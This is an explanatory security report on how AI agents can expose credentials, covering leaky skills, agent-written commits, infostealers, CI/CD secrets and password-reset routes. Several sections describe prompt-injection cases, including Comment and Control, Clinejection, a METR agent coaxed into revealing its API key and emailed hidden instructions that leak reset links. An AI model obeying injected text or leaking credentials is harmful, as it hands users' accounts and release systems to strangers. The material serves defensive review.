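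At these two rates, an agent with 20 randomly chosen skills has about a 46 per cent chance of having at least one that leaks in some way, and a 12 per cent chance of having at least one with a credential in its files. Either figure could be too high or too low for a real agent, because users choose skills by popularity and the study didn't weight its sample by installations.

Chen and colleagues call 89.6 per cent of the affected skills exploitable, which means that the leak occurs in normal use. They ran the skills with fake credentials, so the figure doesn't show whether the real keys in published skills were live. They also found credentials in more than 50 forks after the developers had deleted them from the original skills.

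### Commits written with an agent

New commits can add secrets to a clean repository, and agents now write much of the new code. According to GitGuardian, the number of public GitHub commits that name Claude as a co-author rose from 22 in January 2025 to 2.16 million in December. Over the year, 3.2 per cent of these commits leaked a secret, compared with 1.5 per cent of all public commits.

The monthly figures are less alarming. The rate for Claude Code commits peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 in August, about 2.4 times the human baseline, and fell to 13 per 1,000 by December, which matched the baseline. The yearly average of 32 per 1,000 is higher than the peak month, which is impossible if both measure the same thing, so GitGuardian must have counted or filtered the commits differently. The rise and fall are therefore more trustworthy than the claim that Claude Code doubled the leak rate.

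GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, but the rate had peaked before then. Commit size may explain part of the difference, because from April onwards Claude Code commits had about twice as many lines as human ones, and a longer commit has more room for a secret. The co-author line is also an imperfect label, because a developer can delete it, and GitGuardian then cannot tell the commit from a human one.

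Even at the human rate of 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, Claude Code commits would have added about 28,000 secrets to public GitHub in December 2025 alone. That rate averages one secret per 77 commits, though secrets cluster in some repositories and are absent from many others. A busy team can make 77 commits in a week, so a reviewer who relies on a clean scan also needs every later commit scanned.

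## What infostealers show about reading a workstation

An agent on a developer's computer usually runs under the developer's own user account, so its file reader can open far more than the project folder. An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, cookies, keys and files from a computer and sends them to its operator, and it usually runs under the same account. An agent's file reader can therefore normally get any credential that an infostealer can get just by opening a file.

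Infostealers often need no permissions beyond the user's own. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) reports on 27 infostealer infections that the security company Elastic confirmed on customers' computers. In 12 of them, someone had followed a web page's instructions to copy and run a command, often presented as a verification step. The thefts used programs that the user or the operating system already trusted, such as a browser updater.

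### Places to check before an agent runs

The places where infostealers find credentials make a good checklist for anyone about to start an agent on a workstation.

| Place | What it may contain | Can a plain file reader get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment files in project folders, often named .env | API keys, database passwords | Yes, usually as plain text |
| Shell start-up files | Keys that the user's programs receive as environment variables | Yes |
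| Shell history | Passwords and tokens typed as part of a command | Yes |
| Cloud profiles | Access keys and saved logins | Usually, though some expire within hours |
| Package-manager profiles | Tokens for publishing software | Usually |
| SSH folder | Private keys for logging in to other machines | Yes, but a passphrase or hardware may protect the key |
| Browser profile | Saved passwords and session cookies | Often only in encrypted form |
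| Password managers and system keychains | Passwords, keys, secure notes | Only in encrypted form |
| Agent configuration, memory and transcripts | Keys for AI services and MCP servers, secrets from earlier sessions | Often |
| Build outputs, editor settings and caches | Further copies of any of these | Often |

No single infostealer takes everything in the table. VOLTA-AUTODOXER, a Windows infostealer that Cisco researchers analysed, takes browser passwords, cookies, Microsoft OAuth tokens, SSH keys, cloud keys and saved Wi-Fi passwords, according to Help Net Security's *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data* (2026). Trend Micro found that a version of the macOS infostealer AMOS copied keychains and documents but ignored .env files. A reviewer should therefore check every row.

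AMOS also displayed a fake dialogue box to get the user to type the password that unlocks their encrypted keychain. Without that password, an agent that can only open files can't read the keychain's contents. The encryption no longer protects them if the user also keeps the password in a text file.

The reviewer should run the check from the account the agent will use, because another account may be able to open different files. Asking the agent to search is a bad idea, since every secret it found would enter its context and perhaps a saved transcript.

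### The Shai-Hulud 2 worm

In November 2025, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) provided an unusually large sample of what such places contain. Shai-Hulud 2 spread through JavaScript packages on npm and published the secrets it found on GitHub, where researchers could count them. It worked in four steps:

1. Someone installed an infected package. Packages can run their own scripts during installation, and the worm ran as one of these.
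2. The worm copied the machine's environment variables and searched for secrets with TruffleHog, an ordinary open-source scanner. NHI Management Group lists local files, shell history and cloud credentials among the places it searched.
3. It used a GitHub token to create a public repository and upload the results there.
4. If it had found an npm publishing token, it used the token to infect more packages.

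Unit 42 (2025), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how the worm's first version, which appeared in September 2025, carried out the last step. The worm logged in to npm as the token's owner, identified the other packages that developer maintained, added its own code to them and published new versions. Anyone who installed one of those versions could become the next victim.

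The second step is almost entirely reading, and the last two are writing with credentials obtained by reading. The worm had a valid token with permission to publish, so it didn't have to break into npm. If a read-only agent quoted the same token in an answer, anyone who saw the answer could publish packages too.

The worm could upload secrets even from a machine without a GitHub token. According to GitGuardian, it searched GitHub for an earlier victim's upload and used a working token from it. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 infected packages with over 20 million combined weekly downloads. The download figure reflects the worm's potential reach, not how many machines it infected.

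GitGuardian collected the uploads and scanned them again with its own software because the worm's scan had produced 8.3 million results, many of them false. Some came from the worm's own code, which the scanner had mistaken for credentials. GitGuardian reported 33,185 unique secrets from 6,943 machines, and at least 3,760 of the secrets were still live.

About 11 per cent of the unique secrets were therefore live when GitGuardian tested them. The share was probably higher during the attack, because many owners seem to have revoked their credentials before the test, and GitGuardian couldn't test every type. Some types also stayed live longer. International Business Times UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* reports that the security company Wiz found over 60 per cent of the leaked npm tokens still worked.

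The secrets were unevenly spread, so an average is a poor guide to how many a particular laptop holds. About 30 per cent of machines had more than ten, and 5 per cent had more than 100. These shares imply an average of at least 7.8 secrets per machine, but 33,185 unique secrets on 6,943 machines come to only 4.8. The counts per machine must therefore include repeated copies, or secrets that several machines shared.

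Each live secret appeared in about eight places. GitGuardian says these were on the same machine and included hidden settings files, shell profiles, build outputs, editor settings and tool caches. It had earlier reported that the worm copied GitHub tokens into many of the uploads, so some of the duplication may come from the attack. Even if the true number of copies is three or four, deleting a key from an .env file will often leave others that an agent can read.

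Only a minority of the machines were workstations. GitGuardian classified 59 per cent as CI/CD runners, the machines that automatically build, test and release software, and these have their own secrets. Wiz, which counted uploaded files instead of machines, traced 23 per cent to developers' computers. The sample contains only machines that installed an infected npm package, so it provides no evidence about computers such as an accountant's laptop.

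GitGuardian considers its figures conservative because the worm didn't reach agents' memory folders or editor caches. That is plausible for developers who use agents heavily, but GitGuardian has no comparable count for those folders.

### Why a stolen session cookie works

A second factor protects only the login. After checking the password and the second factor, the website gives the browser a session cookie, which it accepts with every later request as evidence that the user has logged in. Someone who copies the cookie into another browser can therefore use the session without passing either check.

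Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports the same warning from the security company Acronis, that a stolen browser session can open connected cloud applications without a new request for a second factor. VOLTA uses stolen sessions this way, for instance to search the victim's Gmail for receipts that confirm a home address.

A stolen cookie doesn't always work. The session may have ended, the website may detect the change of device, or it may ask for the password again before an important change. Some websites also tie the session to a key on the user's device, which makes a copied cookie useless on another device.

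Chrome and browsers based on it encrypt cookies before saving them to disk, so an agent that reads the cookie file directly can't read the cookies' values. Not every browser does this, so a reviewer should check whether the one in use does. The encryption also doesn't protect copies stored elsewhere, such as in a recording of web traffic that a developer saved while debugging.

Encryption is weaker protection against a program that can run commands. The browser needs to decrypt its cookies whenever the user visits a website, so the key must be on the computer. Operating systems have traditionally released that key to any program running under the user's account. Google has since made it harder for other programs to get Chrome's key on Windows, but this hasn't ended cookie theft. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers, says existing malware has dedicated modules for decrypting Chrome's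 files.

The cookie encryption makes no difference to an agent that operates the user's own browser. The browser decrypts the cookies and adds them to the agent's requests, so the agent can act as the user without seeing a cookie. Such an agent is not read-only unless something else prevents it from clicking buttons and submitting forms.

### Old passwords and the Snowflake intrusions

In 2024, a criminal group broke into the accounts of companies that used Snowflake, a cloud service for storing and analysing data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted*, the security company Mandiant traced every incident it handled to customer credentials, most of which infostealers had copied from computers outside Snowflake. The group offered the stolen data for sale and tried to extort many of the victims.

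Cybersecurity Dive reported that some of the credentials dated back to November 2020, so they still worked more than three years later. Mandiant and Snowflake notified roughly 165 customers that they were potentially exposed, but this isn't a count of confirmed thefts.

CyberMaterial lists three weaknesses that helped the intruders, and each met one of the conditions for a credential to add power. The customers hadn't changed their passwords, so the stolen ones still worked. They hadn't turned on a second factor, so a copied password was enough to log in. They also hadn't restricted logins to trusted locations, so the intruders could use the passwords from anywhere.

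Attackers did not breach Snowflake's own systems, and its customers may not have known the old infostealer logs existed. Saved agent transcripts can create a similar problem, because a password in one may still work years later.

Attackers can also act much faster. In Elastic's 27 cases, they logged in with stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the infection. The sample is small and covers only one company's customers, but eight minutes leaves little time to notice the theft and change a password. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes a slower pattern, using Verizon's annual study of security breaches. For half of the ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak, the leak occurred in the 95 days before the attack. This timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove that the leaked credentials let the attackers in.

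### Infostealers and agent configuration in 2026

The security company Flashpoint counted 7.4 million infected devices and 1.7 billion stolen credentials in the first half of 2026, in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). The number of devices rose 27 per cent from the previous six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months* (2026). The number of credentials was only slightly above the 2025 average of about 1.65 billion per half-year, based on the full-year total of 3.3 billion that Flashpoint's *Identity Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) gives.

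Companies' totals for 2025 differ widely. Flashpoint counted 11.1 million infected devices. KELA, another company that tracks stolen data, counted about 3.9 million devices and at least 347 million credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Track 2.9 Billion Compromised Credentials* (2026). Flashpoint's credential count is more than nine times as high. Each company can count only the stolen data it obtains, and they may treat duplicates differently. The figures show that infostealers are common, but a reviewer can't use them to estimate how likely a given computer is to be infected.

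Hudson Rock examined an infostealer infection on the computer of someone who used OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. The malware copied files by extension and folder name, without any code specific to OpenClaw, and obtained the agent's configuration, an access token, a private key, and memory files that probably described the user's daily life. An attacker could use the token to connect to the agent remotely only if the computer accepted remote connections. Binding the token to the private key would not have helped, because the key was in an ordinary file that the malware also copied.

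Hudson Rock expected malware authors to add dedicated code for agent files, and at least one has. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (2026) reports that the security company Symantec found new versions of the Aoki infostealer that take credential and session files from Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and other coding assistants. Earlier versions ignored these files. Symantec warns that the stolen tokens can also expose the repositories and cloud services connected to a developer's account.

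Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, covers attackers' use of AI more broadly. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google's researchers found a criminal server holding more than 23,800 harvested secrets, including API keys for cloud and AI services. The server had a dashboard for organising the secrets and checking which ones worked. The published accounts don't give the number that worked. The system behind the dashboard also searched for weaknesses in servers, so the total doesn't measure what workstations contain.

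In a separate case, an attacker used an AI coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that compromised thousands of credentials in less than six hours. A person still chose the goal and wrote the prompt. Google says it has not yet seen criminals use fully autonomous attack systems against real targets.

Agent credentials have their own resale value. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026, and that criminals are extending their searches to the configuration files of AI development tools. A workstation review from two years ago may not have covered those files.

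### How an agent differs from malware

An infostealer goes through its list of locations whether or not the files there relate to the user's work. An agent reads what its task seems to require. If a developer asks it to fix the layout of a web page, it may read a dozen source files and never open the SSH folder. The infostealer's list therefore shows what an agent could read, which is usually far more than it does read.

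Malware can also run programs, decrypt browser data and send everything to its operator. An agent that can only read files can do none of this directly, so a company that judged it by everything VOLTA can steal would overestimate the risk, particularly from browser passwords.

An agent may find some secrets that malware would miss. A simple infostealer searches for known file names and patterns, so it can miss a note such as "same password as last year, but with a 7 at the end". A language model can interpret the note and look for last year's password. Malware authors have begun to use this ability. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described QUIETVAULT, an infostealer that takes GitHub and npm tokens and then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for other secrets.

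The difference in purpose also matters less once an attacker controls the agent. In one of Elastic's cases, an attacker with access to a Mac ran commands through the ChatGPT desktop application, which read an internal document about company infrastructure and then accessed the user's saved passwords. Elastic found no sign of a fault in the application. Mike Nichols, who runs Elastic's security business, warns that an agent under an attacker's control "looks exactly like the employee who installed it", so malware detection software may not flag it.

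An attacker may not need access to the computer's files to steal a credential. Biometric Update describes a case at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which someone found an exposed control page for an agent and prompted the agent to reveal the API key for its model provider. The attacker used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the model credits consumed would have been worth about $600,000.

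## Secrets in build and release systems

CI/CD runners made up more than half of the machines in the Shai-Hulud 2 sample. They need credentials because they publish packages, install software on servers and change repositories. Many teams now run agents on them, for instance to review proposed code or sort bug reports. Such an agent may be able to read release credentials while it processes text written by strangers.

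### How a job gets its secrets

GitHub's own automation service, GitHub Actions, is the most widely used CI/CD service on the site, according to *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026). A team describes each automated process in a file called a workflow, which it keeps in the repository. The made-up workflow below has an agent review each pull request, which is a proposed change to the code:

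```
on: pull_request_target
permissions:
  contents: write
  pull-requests: write
jobs:
  review:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    env:
      NPM_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.NPM_TOKEN }}
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
      - uses: example/review-agent@v1
        with:
          api-key: ${{ secrets.MODEL_KEY }}
          prompt: "Review: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"
```

The job gets its secrets as follows:

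1. Someone opens a pull request. This event matches the trigger in the first line, so GitHub queues a run. According to GitHub's *Secrets reference*, GitHub reads the secrets of the repository and the organisation at this point.
2. GitHub sends the job to a runner, in this case a fresh virtual machine. As Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025), in *Granite*, explain, the job's data include a repository token called GITHUB_TOKEN, which stops working when the job ends.
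3. The runner fills in the secrets that the workflow names. GitHub's *Secrets* gives two ways to pass one on: as an environment variable or as an input to an action, which is a reusable component that often comes from a third party.
4. The runner carries out the steps in order. They share a file system, so if one step writes a credential to a settings file, later steps can read it.
5. The runner saves whatever the steps print in a log, and replaces any secret it recognises there with asterisks.

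The agent in this example needs the model key, but it can also get NPM_TOKEN, which permits publishing packages, because the workflow sets that variable for the whole job. The agent may not need a command line, because Linux presents each program's environment variables as a file, which a file-reading tool can open if it runs under the same account. Moazen and colleagues add that every step can access the repository token, even if the workflow never passes it on.

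A single line in a workflow can pass all of a repository's secrets to another workflow. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) gives an example from the web framework Next.js, which uses the line "secrets: inherit".

### Why a reviewing agent may hold release credentials

An outsider usually proposes a change from a fork. GitHub's ordinary trigger, `pull_request`, runs the workflow file from the proposed change, which the outsider can edit, so GitHub gives the run a read-only repository token and withholds the other secrets. The `pull_request_target` trigger runs the workflow file from the repository's default branch, so GitHub supplies the secrets and allows a token with write access.

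GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes this arrangement as safe by default, because the outsider's code doesn't run. It becomes dangerous if the workflow fetches that code and runs it, for instance to test it. GitHub therefore tells developers to make sure a job with secrets only inspects the code as data.

Prompt injection works through text that an agent merely reads, so restricting the agent to inspecting text as data doesn't make it safe. The example workflow fetches only the team's own code, but it puts the pull request's title, which a stranger can write, straight into the prompt.

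Teams also have a reason to choose a trigger that supplies secrets, because a hosted model usually requires an API key and an ordinary pull_request run from a fork wouldn't receive it. Workflows that start when someone opens an issue (a bug report or request) or posts a comment can also have secrets.

In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched 13,392 workflows that use AI for injection vulnerabilities. They built a tool that traces outsiders' text into a prompt and then to whatever the model or its answer can affect. The tool reported 519 cases, and the researchers reviewed them by hand and judged 496 to be exploitable, or about 3.7 for every 100 workflows. In a sample of other tools' alerts, they also found 13 cases that their tool had missed, so the true number is probably higher.

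Exploitable here means that an outsider could influence what the workflow does, which may be as minor as adding the wrong label to an issue. An exploitable workflow would not necessarily leak a secret. But 307 of the cases involved running commands or other tools, and a command can usually read the job's environment variables.

In 419 cases, the outsider influenced a later script through the model's answer. An agent with no write tools can therefore still cause a change if a script acts on its answer.

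An attack on one job can also spread to another. Wang and colleagues describe the security company Snyk's analysis of an attack called Clinejection. The attack began with prompt injection through an issue, then altered the cache of files that later jobs reuse. This compromised a separate release workflow, which let the attacker publish an unauthorised package.

### What to check, in order

A reviewer can check a job that runs an agent in this order:

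1. **Who can trigger the job?** The "on" line gives the events, and the agent's settings may restrict which users count. Wang and colleagues found such a restriction in only 21 of 1,033 AI-related actions. The reviewer should also ask who wrote the text, because a maintainer or a timer may start an agent that then reads a stranger's issue.
2. **Which secrets does it receive?** The reviewer should look at the variables for the whole job as well as the agent's own step, at any "inherit" line, and at files that earlier steps leave behind. A checkout step, for example, may save the repository token for later Git commands.
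3. **What may its repository token write?** The "permissions" lines list this. Without them, the repository's default applies, and it can include write access to most kinds of content. Write access to "contents" permits changing the code, "packages" permits replacing published packages, and "actions" permits changing workflows.
4. **Can the agent post or reach the network?** Comments, labels, new issues and commits can all carry a secret out, as can a web request. An agent with a command line may have more ways out than its list of tools suggests.
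5. **What do the logs reveal?** The reviewer should find out who can read them, how long GitHub keeps them, and whether they contain the agent's full transcript.

In the example, anyone with a GitHub account can trigger the job if the repository is public. The job has a publishing token, a model key, and a repository token that can change code and comment on pull requests. Whoever triggered the job can read those comments. Removing the publishing token and the permission to write code would make the job much safer, and the agent could still do all its reviews.

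Moazen and colleagues analysed 12,915 jobs from popular GitHub repositories and found that 46.3 per cent had more permissions than they needed.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan showed that strangers could make three widely used agents leak credentials from GitHub Actions. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

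According to Guan's summary in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), all three agents read titles, issues and comments as part of their task, then used tools based on what they had read. The same environment held the repository's keys. The researchers used this shared weakness to obtain API keys and access tokens.

The attack didn't need a server outside GitHub. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how GitHub carried both the malicious text and the stolen secrets, which is why Guan named the method Comment and Control. A network filter would not have been enough, because most filters on such a runner must allow GitHub. Operators would also have to restrict the agent's ability to post.

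Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that all three vendors paid Guan a reward for reporting the problem. None had published an advisory or requested an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, at the time. Guan told Lyons that some users were still on a vulnerable version. A reviewer who searched the catalogue for these agents would have found nothing, so checking the agent's version and the job's secrets is more reliable.

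These were demonstrations by researchers, so they don't show how often criminals do the same, but they are strong evidence against relying on the model to refuse. Many vulnerable workflows in Wang and colleagues' study simply told the agent to ignore injected instructions. The researchers consider this insufficient because the same model reads both the instruction and the attack. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, reviewed 142 studies of coding with AI and found that most defences depend on the model's judgement.

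### The compromise of tj-actions/changed-files

The third-party action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a pull request changes. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack Puts Thousands of Projects at Risk* (Gooding, 2025) reports that on 14 March 2025, an attacker with access to the action's repository moved the version labels v1 through v45.0.7 to a malicious commit. Many workflows refer to an action by its version label, and those that used these labels ran the new code without anyone having edited them.

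According to Moazen and colleagues, the code copied the memory of the runner's worker process, which carries out the job's steps, and printed the credentials it found there to the log. Passing a secret to only one step may therefore not protect it from hostile code in another step of the same job.

The security company StepSecurity, which discovered the attack, found no evidence that the code had sent the secrets to a remote address, according to Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack*. Sending them was unnecessary because anyone can read the build logs of a public repository. A read-only agent that helps developers understand failed builds can also read those logs, and often private ones.

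Moazen and colleagues cite an estimate of 23,000 affected repositories. Fewer probably exposed secrets to outsiders, because that required a run during the attack and a log that outsiders could open.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told users in its 2025 alert *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* to look for keys, tokens and private keys in their logs and to rotate any they found. It also warned that the secrets might be encoded twice in Base64. Base64 rewrites data in 64 common characters, and anyone can reverse it.

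The double encoding may get a secret past GitHub's log masking. According to the documentation for GitHub's self-hosted product, the masking searches for exact matches and for common encodings such as Base64, and a string encoded twice may match neither. GitHub acknowledges that masking isn't guaranteed. An agent can also get past the masking by accident, for instance by splitting a key across two lines or quoting only part of it.

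Masking has other gaps. The runner can mask only the secrets that the current job uses. GitHub advises against storing structured data, such as a block of settings, as one secret, because the runner may not mask a password from it that appears on its own. Log masking also doesn't cover comments that an agent posts.

The attack itself seems to have begun with a leaked credential. The maintainers said the attacker had used a bot's personal access token, according to Daily Security Review's *GitHub Action Supply Chain Attack Exposes CI/CD Secrets*. CISA thought an earlier compromise of another action, reviewdog/action-setup, might have made this possible.

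### The Nx packages

In August 2025, attackers released malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects. The malware looked for AI command-line tools on the machines where developers had installed Nx, and used those tools to search for secrets. Ganesan reports that the attack collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The total doesn't separate what the AI tools found from what the malware found by other means, so it is weak evidence of how well agents search.

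Like the QUIETVAULT infostealer, the malware used read access that developers had given their agents for coding. Ganesan attributes the theft to tokens and keys being stored on disk where any local process could read them.

Developers often keep a publishing token on their own computers. Someone who copies the token can publish directly to the package registry without passing the pipeline's tests or approvals, so protecting the pipeline alone does not secure a team's releases.

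### Withholding secrets from untrusted triggers

The most direct remedy is to give no secrets to a job that a stranger can start. For pull requests from forks, this means using the pull_request trigger instead of pull_request_target. If the agent needs a model key, a maintainer can start the job after reading the stranger's text, though a hurried maintainer may miss an instruction hidden in it.

A wave of attacks in 2026 suggests that such precautions help. 三木 (2026) reports in *GitHubに広範なサプライチェーン攻撃 500以上の不正PRで認証情報取得に成功した例も* that an attacker sent more than 500 malicious pull requests to projects that might run them with secrets. Most targets had restricted their workflows and suffered no harm. The security company Wiz put the success rate below 10 per cent, which could still mean almost 50 successful attacks.

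GitHub also made the defaults safer in June 2026 by releasing a version of its checkout action that blocks common ways of fetching a fork's code into a job with secrets (GitHub, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) notes that the new version doesn't block code fetched in other ways, such as with Git commands, or code from unrelated repositories. It also can't help if an agent reads malicious text in a title, because that attack involves no code.

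GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announces a broader block. From 2 December 2026, public repositories will reject the `pull_request_target` trigger unless a policy explicitly allows it. Private and internal repositories are exempt. The block also doesn't apply to issue and comment triggers, and issues were the source of the text in 86.5 per cent of Wang and colleagues' cases.

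Warnings about unsafe settings continued in November, when the Python experts Seth Larson and Mike Fiedler cautioned that certain triggers could let a stranger run code with access to a repository's secrets (Delgado, 2026, *Expertos en Python alertan de un grave fallo en GitHub*).

### Separate jobs and read-only tokens

A team can also separate the agent's job from the jobs that write to the repository and publish releases. The agent runs with a read-only repository token and no publishing credentials. It returns a short answer, such as a label for an issue, and a job without a model checks the label against a permitted list before applying it. The publishing credentials stay in a release workflow that only maintainers can start.

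This works because jobs run on separate machines and don't share files by default. GitHub can also attach secrets to an environment, such as "production", and withhold them until a named person approves the job. An environment can also be restricted to certain branches. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announces that GitHub now compares the list of allowed branches with the reference on which the run executes, so an outsider can't qualify by giving a fork's branch a matching name.

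Separating the agent's job from the release job fails if the release job trusts something the agent's job produced. The Clinejection attack crossed between jobs through the cache, and a free-text answer from the agent can carry an attacker's instructions into a script. Limiting the agent to a list of permitted answers removes much of this risk, but the agent can still choose a permitted answer for a bad reason. Requiring a person's approval helps only if that person actually checks the release.

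GitHub recommends giving the repository token read access to the code by default and adding permissions only for the jobs that need them. With read access alone, an agent can't use the token to change anything. This restriction doesn't limit other secrets in the job, such as a personal access token with write access to several repositories, and it doesn't keep private code confidential if the agent can send out what it reads.

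GitHub sets these permissions for a whole job, so an agent running in one step also gets the permissions that other steps need. Moazen and colleagues built Granite, which sets them for each step. It gives each step a stand-in token, and a separate controller adds the real token only to permitted requests. In jobs with excessive permissions, Granite removed write access from about 83 per cent of the steps that had it, and steps took on average 7.9 per cent longer. Granite works only on runners that a team operates itself, and it protects only the repository token. Credential proxies apply a similar idea to other secrets.

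### Replacing stored keys with OIDC and trusted publishing

A pipeline can release software without storing a long-lived key. Identity federation lets one service accept another's statement about who is making a request. Pipelines usually do this with OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for signed identity statements:

1. The owner of a cloud account records which repository, branch and workflow may get access, and with what permissions.
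2. When the job runs, it asks GitHub for a signed statement that gives its repository, branch and workflow.
3. The job sends the statement to the cloud provider.
4. The provider checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with the owner's rule. If they match, it returns a credential that expires soon, often within an hour.

Trusted publishing applies the same method to package registries such as npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python. The registry accepts a new version from the workflow the package's owner named, so nobody has to keep a publishing token in GitHub's secrets or on a laptop. An agent that reads the repository, its settings or an old log then finds no publishing token to copy.

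The owner must still revoke the old tokens, because setting up trusted publishing doesn't necessarily disable them. The trusted publishing rule also has to be narrow, because if it accepts any workflow in the repository, an agent's review job may also qualify for release credentials.

Code inside an approved release job can still request a statement, exchange it for a temporary credential and use that credential. If an agent runs in that job, text written by a stranger could steer it into publishing something, and the registry would receive a genuine request from the right workflow. The temporary credential is also usually a bearer credential, so anyone who steals a copy can use it until it expires. Keeping agents out of release jobs is therefore necessary even when the pipeline stores no keys.

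Ganesan points out that these identity systems have no step for human approval and work poorly on developers' laptops. Ganesan's design combines trusted publishing with a requirement that a person approve each release. That would stop an agent from publishing alone, if the approver examines the package's contents.

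## How reading email and text messages can lead to account takeover

An outsider can cause new credentials to arrive in an inbox. Anyone who knows a person's email address can ask a shop or social network to send a password-reset link to it, and whoever reads the message can use the link. Access to an inbox therefore works like a credential for many other accounts, even if no message in it contains a password.

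### What needs reading and what anyone can request

A typical password reset works as follows:

1. Someone opens a service's login page, clicks "Forgot password" and enters an email address.
2. The service sends a link or a short code to that address.
3. Someone opens the link, or types the code into the page that asked for it.
4. That person chooses a new password.

An attacker needs access to the inbox only to get the emailed link or code, and can do everything else from any computer. An agent that can only read email therefore completes the attack if it passes the message on to the attacker.

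A sign-in link logs the user in without a password. The owner's password still works after someone else uses the link, so the owner has less reason to notice the login. A one-time code usually works only on the page that requested it, so a stranger who starts the login needs someone to pass on the code within minutes. If the service accepts a code for account recovery, the stranger may not need the password.

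Anyone can send email to the same inbox, so an attacker can use it to give the agent instructions. On Kim and colleagues' scales, a read-only mail assistant can be at the riskiest level for both reliance on untrusted data and access to sensitive data.

An attacker could email a hidden instruction to the owner and then request a password reset for the owner's account. An assistant that summarises new mail would read both the attacker's message and the reset email. If it follows the instruction, it may leak the reset link through an image address, as in the attack on ChatGPT's Mac application. An assistant that processes each message on arrival could also leak a ten-minute code before it expires. One that runs once a day would usually be too late to leak a working code, though a reset link might still be valid.

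If the assistant can also open web addresses, it may start a logged-in session itself just by opening a sign-in link.

### Account access graphs

Account recovery makes accounts depend on each other, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time can miss a route from one to another. Hammann, Radomirović and colleagues introduced a way to calculate these routes in *User Account Access Graphs* (2019). Their graphs represent a person's accounts, devices, credentials, keys and documents as nodes, and show which nodes give access to which others.

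Access conditions combine in two ways. "All of" requires every item, such as a password and a code from a phone, while "any of" requires only one, such as either the password or a reset link. Unlike in the take-grant model, a path through the graph is not always enough to open an account, because it may not supply every item that an "all of" condition requires.

*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) uses these graphs to score the security of real accounts. An "all of" condition gets the score of its strongest part. An "any of" condition gets the score of its weakest, so adding a recovery option can never make an account harder to break into. For example, an account with an excellent password that can be reset by email scores no higher than the email account.

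Being logged in to one account can also give access to another. *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021) gives the example of an Expedia account that anyone logged in to the linked Gmail account can open without further checks. Permission to read Gmail messages is not the same as being logged in to the Google account, so a reviewer should draw the two as separate nodes.

### A household example

Suppose a household has eight online accounts, and a stranger who knows none of the passwords can see everything the household's AI assistant reads. The table shows how the stranger could try to get into the accounts, and which ones they could take over if the assistant reads the household's email, text messages or both.

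| Account | Way in without knowing the password | Email | Texts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | Link by email | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notes app | Link by email | Yes | No | Yes |
| Home cameras | Password saved in the notes app | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grocery delivery | Any of: code by email, code by text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Messaging app | Code by text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Document storage | All of: link by email, code by text | No | No | Yes |
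| Bank | All of: code by text, customer number from a statement in the document storage | No | No | Yes |
| Tax account | All of: link by email, code from an authenticator app | No | No | No |

The calculation repeats until nothing changes, like the one for effective authority. In the first round, an agent that can read both email and texts gains access to the shop, the notes app, the grocery account, the messaging app and the document storage. The notes contain the camera password and the stored documents include a bank statement, so in the second round it also gains access to the cameras and the bank account. The third round adds no further access, so the calculation stops.

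An agent can take over four accounts by reading email alone and two by reading text messages alone. By reading both, it can take over seven, including the document storage and bank accounts, which it can't take over with either one alone. A reviewer who approved the two permissions on different days, looking only at what each one opens, would miss that the two together give the agent access to the bank account.

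### How often email or text alone is enough

In *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?*, Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) tried to recover their own test accounts at five services. At Amazon, Dropbox, LinkedIn and the games shop GOG, they needed only an emailed code or link to reset the password of an account that had no second factor, though they sometimes had to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated programs) first. When they repeated the tests through Tor, an anonymity network that websites often treat as suspicious, the only extra obstacle was a CAPTCHA, which would hardly delay a person who already had the code.

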